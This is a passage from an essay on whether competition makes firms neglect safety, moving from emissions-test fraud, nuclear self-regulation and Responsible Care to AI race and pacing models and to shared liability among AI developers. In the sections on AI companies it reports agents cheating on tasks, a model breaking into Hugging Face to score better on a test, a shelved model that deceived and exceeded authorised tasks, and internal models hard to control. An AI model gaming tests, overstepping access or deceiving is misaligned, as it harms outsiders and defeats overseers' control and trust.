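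Now suppose the same part prevents $100 of harm to passers-by. The buyer gains nothing from it and will choose the machine that costs $40 less. A maker with no rivals could pay for the part out of its profits, though it would have no financial reason to. A maker with many rivals and thin profits might go out of business if it tried. This is the reasoning behind the pessimistic claim that when customers can't see a danger, or when it harms outsiders, firms that save money by ignoring it will take business from firms that don't.

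The two claims are compatible because they apply to different dangers. The optimistic claim applies to accidents that hurt customers, as long as customers know the risk. The pessimistic claim applies to accidents that hurt third parties, even if everybody knows the risk, because the people in danger aren't the ones choosing what to buy. It also applies to dangers hidden from customers, at least until enough of them get hurt for the others to notice.

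Liability can protect the passers-by. If the maker expects to pay them the full $100 in damages, leaving out the part costs it a net $60 per machine, however many rivals it has. This is why, as Trout notes, the simplest economic models predict that competition won't reduce care for outsiders. But if the maker expects to pay only $30 of each $100, because victims often can't prove their case, the part costs the maker more than it saves. Competition then reduces safety by removing the spare profit that a well-meaning firm could have spent on doing more than the law required.

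More competition doesn't always increase safety, even when accidents harm a firm's own customers. Safety research usually costs the same however many products a firm sells. If a $50 million project would make each machine worth $1 more to its buyer, a firm that sells 60 million machines will pay for it, but two firms that sell 30 million each won't. Trout also reports models in which reputation gives a firm less reason to be careful when it has more rivals. In other models, firms with very similar products spend too much on safety to win one another's customers. Economic theory alone doesn't settle how much competition is best.

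### Whether markets punish polluters

If customers and business partners shun companies that harm outsiders, a polluter should lose more than the law makes it pay. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, looked for that extra loss in share prices. For example, if a company has to pay $100 million in fines and clean-up costs and its market value falls by $150 million, the other $50 million may be investors' estimate of the business it will lose.

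*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. Researchers measured how each company's shares moved over two days around the first press report, and could document fines for 148 of the cases. The companies' market value fell by about the amount of the legal penalties, so on average nearly all of the punishment seems to have come from the law.

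Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. They also studied more recent cases, in which share prices fell by less, and again found no significant penalty beyond the legal one. This is some of the best evidence for the pessimistic claim, because pollution mostly hurts people who aren't the polluter's customers. But share prices reflect only losses that investors foresee, so the method would miss customers who left unexpectedly over several years. It also covers only violations that became public. DuPont's shareholders could not react in 1984, because the company had not disclosed its tap-water tests.

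An explosion is much harder to conceal. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005, involving 38 listed companies. Over two days, the companies lost an average of 1.3% of their value, or $306 million, relative to an estimate of how their shares would normally have moved with the market.

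The losses were larger when the accidents were worse. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of about $164 million, and a toxic release with a further $1 billion, though the plausible range for a release is $190 million to $1.8 billion. Companies with more past accidents also lost more, perhaps because investors saw repeated accidents as a sign of bad management rather than bad luck.

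The figure of $164 million per casualty is about sixteen times the value that American regulators put on a life, but it may partly reflect other losses. An explosion that injures more people probably also wrecks more of the plant and leads to bigger fines, and the study didn't control for the damage to the plant. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna measured the fall in value from all causes, whereas Karpoff and colleagues measured what remained after legal penalties, so both results can be right. Investors may punish a company for a toxic release mainly because they expect the courts to.

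In the earlier example, a $4 million cooling system cut a plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points. If an accident lowered the firm's market value by the average $306 million, that reduction in risk would be worth $1.8 million a year to the owners, which isn't enough to pay for the system. If a toxic release added $1 billion to the loss, the reduction would be worth a further $6 million a year, which is more than enough. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna themselves doubt that the expected fall is a serious enough threat to managers.

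An older study they cite, of 67 American airline crashes, fits neither claim well. It found that each death or serious injury cost the airline's shareholders only about $38,000 in 1985 money. If investors punish firms most for endangering customers, airlines should have lost far more. Insurance may have covered most of the cost, and many travellers may have assumed that the next flight would be as safe as ever.

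### Inspectors who lose customers by being strict

Sometimes customers want a service that harms other people. New York drivers must get their cars' emissions tested each year, mostly at private garages. The owner of a dirty car wants it to pass, even though people nearby would prefer that it fail. A garage that fails the car may lose the owner's repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year.

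*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites between 2007 and 2010. For each additional rival within 0.2 miles, a site's pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that each additional rival led a site to pass roughly one more in every 100 cars that should have failed. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

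Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating, because garages in areas with many rivals might simply have had cleaner cars or better mechanics. They found that nearby rivals did not increase leniency at 442 sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. At other garages, extra rivals increased leniency mainly for cars from 2000 or earlier and made almost no difference for newer ones. Mechanics can hide a fault by wiping a car's computer before the test, and the rules made this much easier with the older cars.

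New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established ones. They needed customers quickly and couldn't attract them with a discount because the state fixed the price of a test. If garages could set their own prices, they might compete by charging less instead, so the effect could be smaller. But the finding on newer cars applies more widely, because it suggests that competition led to cheating mainly where cheating was easy.

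Volkswagen is a larger example of the same problem. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the company cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and is still a giant. It makes a similar point about Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system before two crashes killed 346 people. Volkswagen's cheating hurt outsiders and Boeing's flaw hurt passengers who had no way of seeing it, so both cases fit the pessimistic claim. But the companies' survival is only weak evidence that the market failed to punish them, because a very large company can lose a lot of money for cutting corners and still remain very large.

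### Airlines and nuclear plants after deregulation

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each one's accident rate with its profit margin the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, which for a typical airline in the 1980s meant 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

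Rose found an even stronger link when she compared each airline with itself over time, which suggests that money itself mattered, and not only that good managers are good at both profits and safety. The effect was largest at smaller airlines and hardly visible at the biggest ones. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the biggest airlines more closely, or that those airlines could raise money more easily in a bad year. The pressure to survive that Trout describes may also have played a part, because a firm that mainly fears going bankrupt from poor sales moves closer to bankruptcy with every dollar it spends on safety.

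Rose found no increase in the danger of American flying after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes. An increase would be expected if competition lowers profits and low profits cause accidents, but her data would not easily reveal a small one, because accidents were rare and better technology was reducing them throughout the period. Later work also complicates the link between profits and accidents. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found them safest when their profits were far above or far below recent levels. Managers just short of a financial target may be the most tempted to save on maintenance.

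Competition does not appear to have made American nuclear reactors less safe, although many people worried that it would lead owners to neglect safety. Around 2000, about half of the country's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these reactors before and after their sale with those that stayed under price regulation, which helps to separate the effect of the sales from nationwide trends. Sudden unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the reactors that changed hands, even though those reactors were producing considerably more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

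Hausman thinks the new owners ran their reactors more safely because an unsafe reactor has to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour loses $720,000 each day it is idle. Under the old rules, a utility had less reason to care because it could pass many of its costs on to customers. The new owners improved maintenance to keep their reactors running, and the neighbours benefited too. Customers weren't choosing the safer plants, since a household can't tell which reactor its electricity comes from.

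Hausman cautions that this result is based on smaller events that are probably correlated with the risk of a meltdown, because she could not measure that risk itself. She also notes that the incentive depends on a regulator that will close an unsafe plant, and that it weakens when a plant is about to retire, because little future profit is at stake.

Other evidence also favours competition. In *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), Jie Chen and three other finance researchers report less misconduct at companies that faced stronger threats from rivals. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts had suddenly let in foreign competitors, which is better evidence that competition was the cause. Firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had fewer injuries, and the effect was strongest where managers had most opportunity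 to be lazy. Managers at a company with no rivals may have money to spare for safety, but they can also waste it or neglect their jobs.

The studies disagree largely because carelessness affected the firms differently. Careless reactor owners lost output, while careless garages gained customers, at least until an inspector caught them. The broader research on industrial pollution is also mixed, as one would expect. Trout cites one study in which firms in concentrated industries invested more in pollution control and a later one that contradicts it. It helps to know, when predicting the effect of competition in a new industry, whether the precautions that protect outsiders also protect the firm's product or keep its plant running.

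### A race that the careless can win

Much of the worry about AI concerns competition to build something first, before there are customers to please. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing. If it does, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing. With e at 0 they don't care who wins, and with e at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

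Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both know this, and e is 1. The weaker team would take almost any gamble to avoid losing. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4, and the weaker team can beat it by choosing 0.25. The stronger team is sure of winning only if it lowers its safety to 0.2, which brings an 80% chance of disaster.

The stronger team can be safer if the teams dislike each other less. With e at 0.5, it can raise its safety to 0.4. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to drop its safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of winning 1. The weaker team does at least as well by letting the stronger team win, which gives it a 40% chance of getting 0.5. In general, the leader can set its safety at its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

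Adding teams raises the chance of disaster because it usually shrinks the leader's advantage over the runner-up. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information about capabilities also raises the risk. If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they can see that the race is close, they cut safety almost to nothing.

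These percentages depend on the numbers put into the model, so they shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The model's most important assumption is that safety always slows a team down. The reactor owners' experience suggests that it doesn't always, because their maintenance helped both safety and output. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators. The race happens only once, and each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down in return for a rival doing the same, which any agreement to slow down would require.

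Askell and colleagues question whether AI development has a finish line. Companies may instead keep racing to stay ahead, and one that falls behind can sometimes do well by copying the leader and avoiding its mistakes. If coming second isn't so bad, there is less reason to cut corners. They also note that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger. So the safest number of frontier developers may be smaller for dangers caused by cutting corners than for coercive use, where a long lead is itself a concern.

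### What has happened to careless AI companies

Self-driving cars are the best example for people who think the market will punish careless AI companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the safer companies in that industry have been more successful commercially. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and two years later Uber sold its self-driving division. In 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

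The companies did not get away with these accidents, although the pessimistic claim implies they should have, since both victims were outsiders. Everyone could see whose car was responsible, and within weeks California suspended Cruise's permits, which stopped its driverless service in the state regardless of what its passengers thought. Both projects were also losing a lot of money, so an owner might have given up on them anyway. I think this is good evidence that careless companies can lose when accidents are visible and a regulator can take their cars off the road. It is much weaker evidence about harm that nobody can trace, like the RubyGems attack in its first four months.

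There is now some data on how AI models differ in behaviour. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

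Some companies with low cheating rates are doing very well. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. This fits the optimistic claim, since an agent that fakes its results is a bad product. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are also among the most capable models on the market, so customers may be paying for ability and getting honesty along with it. Anthropic also earned that revenue before the tracker existed. Google sells both a model that cheated in 8% of runs and one that cheated in 63%, which suggests that some customers either don't know about the difference or accept it in return for other benefits, such as speed or a lower price. A better test would be whether sales of the models that cheat most fall now that the results are public.

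Customers also have some reason to care about cheating, but they have less reason to care what an agent does to other people while it gets their work done. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to do better on a test, and a customer whose task succeeded that way might never learn how. Other customers will want a model with fewer safeguards, as drivers want a lenient garage. Hugging Face had a good reason to switch to a less restrictive model after the attack, but a criminal could have switched just as easily.

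*If Anyone Builds It* uses xAI to argue that AI companies lose little by being reckless. In July 2025, news outlets reported that xAI had won a contract with the US Defense Department around the time its chatbot was calling itself Hitler. This shows that a notorious failure doesn't always deter even a buyer that sounds cautious, though not how many other contracts xAI lost because of it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. In a story Reuters relayed on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

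So competition did not force OpenAI to release its model before fixing it. In the race model, a company that stops to fix its model loses, but OpenAI seems to have been delayed by a month or two and ended up with the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. However, deception and unauthorised actions annoy customers as well as endangering outsiders, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution so soon after the Hugging Face attack, including lawsuits and a planned share sale. The decision would be stronger evidence of concern for outsiders if the fault had been one that customers didn't mind.

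Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

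The employees' fears don't measure how dangerous the models are, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. But if the report is right, the companies are giving up sales, at least for now, by keeping their best products off the market. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competitors will sell anything. Customers may be part of the reason, since a business would not want an agent that its maker can't control.

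The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Customers would have no influence over that use, because refusing to buy a dangerous model doesn't stop a company from using it in its own research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. A powerful internal model can also help its owner build the next one faster, so a company that stopped using such a model while its rivals continued could fall behind without customers noticing.

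## Cooperation among rivals

A company that gives up a dangerous model on its own may only hand the lead to a rival. If its rivals gave up theirs at the same time, none of them would fall behind. Firms in some dangerous industries have done something similar by holding one another to safety standards that few would have kept alone.

Rival firms have a reason to restrain one another when an accident at one firm hurts the rest. Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would cost its owner $300 million and each of nine rivals $100 million, because the government would tighten the rules for everybody. A precaution costing $4 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an explosion by one percentage point. That would save the owner only $3 million a year on average, so the owner won't pay for it. But it would save the rivals a total of $9 million a year, so they want the owner to take it. They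 need a way to find out whether the owner has done so, and somebody has to be able to punish an owner who hasn't.

Rivals care about deaths among the plant's neighbours only as far as those deaths lead to new rules or lost sales. An industry that polices itself can therefore still ignore harm that nobody traces back to it, like the harm from DuPont's C8.

### How nuclear operators police one another

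American reactor owners have a lot to lose from one another's accidents, because a meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor and the owners would share the insurance bill. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a panel set up by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

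INPO sends teams to inspect plants and grade them. Many of the inspectors work at other utilities, so they know from experience what a badly run reactor looks like. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that around 2011 the teams were visiting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. Once a year, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, so an executive at the bottom of the list has to face the people whose businesses his plant endangers. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO whose title describes how industry leaders had come to see themselves.

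Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed too little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and both the chairman and the president soon left.

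INPO's opinion mattered more to Philadelphia Electric once the NRC had closed the plant, because the company was losing money every day and needed to convince people that it had changed. Without the NRC, the company could probably have gone on ignoring its peers. But people who ran reactors themselves could tell a board that its top managers were the problem, which a government inspector might have found harder to do.

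Critics thought the regulator relied on the industry too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom shutdown. The official said the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The report also quotes a commissioner who said in 1985 that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%. No American reactor melted down in that time, but this is only mildly encouraging, because the NRC's estimate already gave about even odds of avoiding a severe accident.

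The main evidence for INPO's effectiveness is the fall in serious incidents that Trout credits partly to insurers, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to INPO rather than insurers or the NRC. The Peach Bottom case is better evidence of INPO's own effect, because INPO's criticism came first and achieved little until the NRC acted.

After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. It thought they had a similar reason to, because the industry's reputation and perhaps its survival "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal. The commission wanted any such body to add to government oversight, not replace it. The journal expected oil companies to worry about exposing trade secrets to one another. Nuclear utilities had less to fear from inspectors from other utilities, because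 most utilities sold electricity in separate territories in INPO's early years. AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect, because they compete for the same customers and staff.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to repair after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Canada's chemical trade association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and its American counterpart adopted the programme in 1988. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. But for more than a decade they reported on their own progress, and the American association expelled no one for falling short.

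In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A careless company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others.

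In a 2013 study of 3,278 plants, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of membership in Responsible Care from the effect of the kind of company that joins. They estimated that the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

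In a companion study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found the opposite for accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of more than two-thirds. If both estimates are right, a lack of penalties can't be the whole explanation, because members faced equally weak penalties for polluting and for having accidents. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions do not. Members may have put their effort where their shared reputation was at stake. The estimates depend on how well the studies allowed for companies' reasons for joining, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

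In the mid-2000s the American association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The studies cover earlier years, so their findings describe the programme before these audits.

### A race in which one disaster ruins both firms

A regulator oversaw the reactor owners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a regulator. The firms in their model watch each other and can change speed at any time, whereas the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once.

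Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and the capability frontier is the leading firm's level of capability. A safety threshold, roughly the highest level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. While the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no danger. Pacing means holding AI capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. In the model, firms do this by advancing along the threshold at speed g.

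A firm with capability A earns a profit of e^(αA − βB) when its rival has capability B. α is larger than β because a firm's own progress helps it more than its rival's progress hurts it. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. They run no risk if they both pace, but their profits then grow at only g(α − β).

The simplest version has a constant hazard λ, which means that a disaster is equally likely at every moment the frontier spends above the threshold. If both firms start level with the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

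1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Joint pacing is therefore worth more than joint racing when λ > (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing, so they prefer to pace when the hazard exceeds the lost growth. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the hazard has to exceed 0.1 per unit of time, which is about a 10% chance of disaster each year if the unit is a year. With a hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, joint pacing is worth $5 and joint racing $4.

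Both firms may race even if they would prefer joint pacing. A firm that slows down together with its rival gives up growth but gains from facing a weaker competitor. If the rival keeps racing, the firm doesn't get that gain, so it loses α instead of α − β for each unit of capability it forgoes. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own behaviour, until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α.

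If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, the outcomes are as follows:

| Hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| From 0.1 to 0.25 | Either pacing or racing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not a policy of always racing |

The lower cutoff is the point at which joint pacing becomes more valuable than joint racing, because a firm can always secure at least the value of joint racing by racing itself, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is a separate condition. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can get stuck in a race because each expects the other to keep racing. When danger rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount.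 The cutoffs keep the same form.

Above the upper cutoff, a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival always raced, because slowing down would avoid some danger. A firm that is level with a racing rival would lose profit by slowing down alone without making anyone safer, because the rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

The pacing strategy also lets the firm that is behind race until it catches up, while the leader eventually waits for it. Even firms that follow this strategy won't pause if they have gone too far beyond the threshold, because existing models remain dangerous during the pause. Waiting too long to slow down may therefore remove the incentive to do so. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, two firms that are level would pause if safety could catch up within about a year, but would keep racing if it would take longer.

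Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.1 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.1.

The faster an industry grows, the greater the danger must be before its firms want to slow down. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69. With g at 0.5, they would prefer racing unless the hazard exceeded 0.35, or about a 30% chance of disaster each year. No industry could double its profits forever, but this gives a rough idea of how much danger firms in a fast-growing one might tolerate. The calculation counts only the firms' own lost profits. They would pace at lower levels of danger if they also had to pay for the harm to everybody else, or cared about it.

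Cooperation between the firms doesn't always make the public safer, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that for some values, including those in the example, both firms can earn more by taking long turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm accepts the other's risky turn in exchange for its own.

The assumption that a disaster ruins both firms also matters. It fits a catastrophe that leads governments to ban frontier AI or leaves no customers, but it doesn't fit most accidents. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not end Anthropic's profits, and Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's accident. When customers can move to a safer rival, that rival may even gain from the accident. The careless firm then has a reason to improve, but the rival has little reason to help it.

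### Why hidden models make restraint harder

In the basic model, each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a firm that can keep a new model secret for a fixed period before releasing it. A firm that secretly races for a time L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival may then start racing too, but the first firm keeps its lead and the resulting extra profit.

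In the example with a hazard of 0.15, pacing can last only if the delay is at most about 1.8 years. At a hazard of 0.11, where pacing is only slightly more valuable than racing, the limit is about four months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is, because secret racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. These numbers depend on made-up growth rates, but secrecy seems to do the most damage when firms have only a weak reason to pace.

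Frontier developers keep their strongest models private. The economic model probably understates the problem, because it treats hidden AI models as harmless until they are released. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test, so companies can also endanger one another, and everyone else, with models their rivals know nothing about.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators report on their internal progress. Anthropic has begun to do something similar. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). To reassure rivals, though, the evaluators would also have to be free to tell them, or somebody they trust, when a company was moving faster than it admitted.

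### Attempts to slow AI development

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on AI safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share safety research and, since 2025, information about threats and vulnerabilities. It started without peer inspections like INPO's or a way to penalise members, so it began more like Responsible Care. Elon Musk's company, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's test runs, was not among those six, and the forum can do little about careless companies that don't belong to it.

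Developers' own staff were among the first to ask for more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in favour of pacing, which Fudenberg and Koh cite. In September, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably.

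Amodei (2026) also thinks rivals can improve one another without an agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy responsible practices to avoid losing staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Losing recruits hurts a company because good researchers are scarce, and recruits don't need anyone's permission to go elsewhere. But this works only for practices that recruits can see and care about, and the evidence is Amodei's own account of a strategy he has every reason to defend.

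Anthropic went further in November, when it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also writes that no safety or security incident prompted it.

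The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay before training will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can keep finding better methods to use when training begins. Lifland believes the group's model slightly underestimates the effect, but even double the estimate would be less than a week.

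Both descriptions could be right. Anthropic may lose a lot by releasing its next model later, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also help in ways the forecast doesn't measure, such as making the new model harder to steal. But if the aim is to give safety research more time, pausing pretraining for six weeks is much less effective than slowing research itself.

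Lifland is more enthusiastic about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. The forecasters estimate that applying it throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters estimate would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these estimates are very uncertain because nobody has built the technology they describe. Comparing them is more useful, because unlike a single late start, a short wait that affects every new model adds up.

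Whether rivals respond to one company's pause depends partly on what the companies expect of one another. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a slightly more advanced firm that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the pause leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5%. That loss is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit, but a firm that cared even a little about outsiders, or thought it had a fair chance of persuading its rival, might reasonably take the risk.

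In the model, Anthropic could hope to persuade rivals because they would see the pause and understand its purpose. In reality, they may not know how fast Anthropic's other research is going, and some rivals are in China. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore favours a pause followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

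### Making rivals share the damages

A government could give AI developers a stronger reason to police one another by making them pay for one another's disasters. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers pay the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. He models this on the state funds that make insurance companies cover the claims of an insurer that goes bankrupt.

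A hypothetical developer has $100 billion and might cause an accident that does $300 billion of damage. A $40 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of the accident by 0.02 percentage points, which would prevent an average of $60 million of harm a year. The developer would save only $20 million of that, so it wouldn't buy the precaution. But under shared liability, its rivals would save the other $40 million. They would gain by contributing $25 million to the cost, and the developer would then gain by paying the remaining $15 million. The rivals might instead demand that the developer take the precaution.

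The proposal would therefore use the law to create some of the shared loss that reactor owners already had and that Fudenberg and Koh assume. It would not by itself let rivals inspect or punish a developer. Ben Friedman expects the companies to solve this by negotiating safety agreements with outside audits, or by forming mutual insurers that give better cover to members with higher standards. The companies would have a reason to try, but one that expected to do well by racing could refuse to join.

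One objection is moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer spend everything it has before anyone else pays. In the example, the developer would still lose its whole $100 billion, so it would have as much reason to be careful as it does now. He would consider exceptions for a company whose collapse would make the world less safe, perhaps because it was close to a breakthrough in safety research. But such exceptions would give every large developer a reason to present itself as indispensable.

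The formula for sharing the bill may be a bigger problem. Friedman suggests measuring a company's riskiness by factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how large a developer is. A company that improved its containment would get no discount, and a small, reckless one would pay little. To reward care, an AI scheme would need something like INPO's inspectors, who judge how well people run a plant.

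Shared liability also works only if a court would hold the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It would not have helped with the RubyGems attack while nobody knew who was responsible. And like the members of a mutual insurer, the other developers might be unable to pay after a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

### When the power to punish becomes the power to collude

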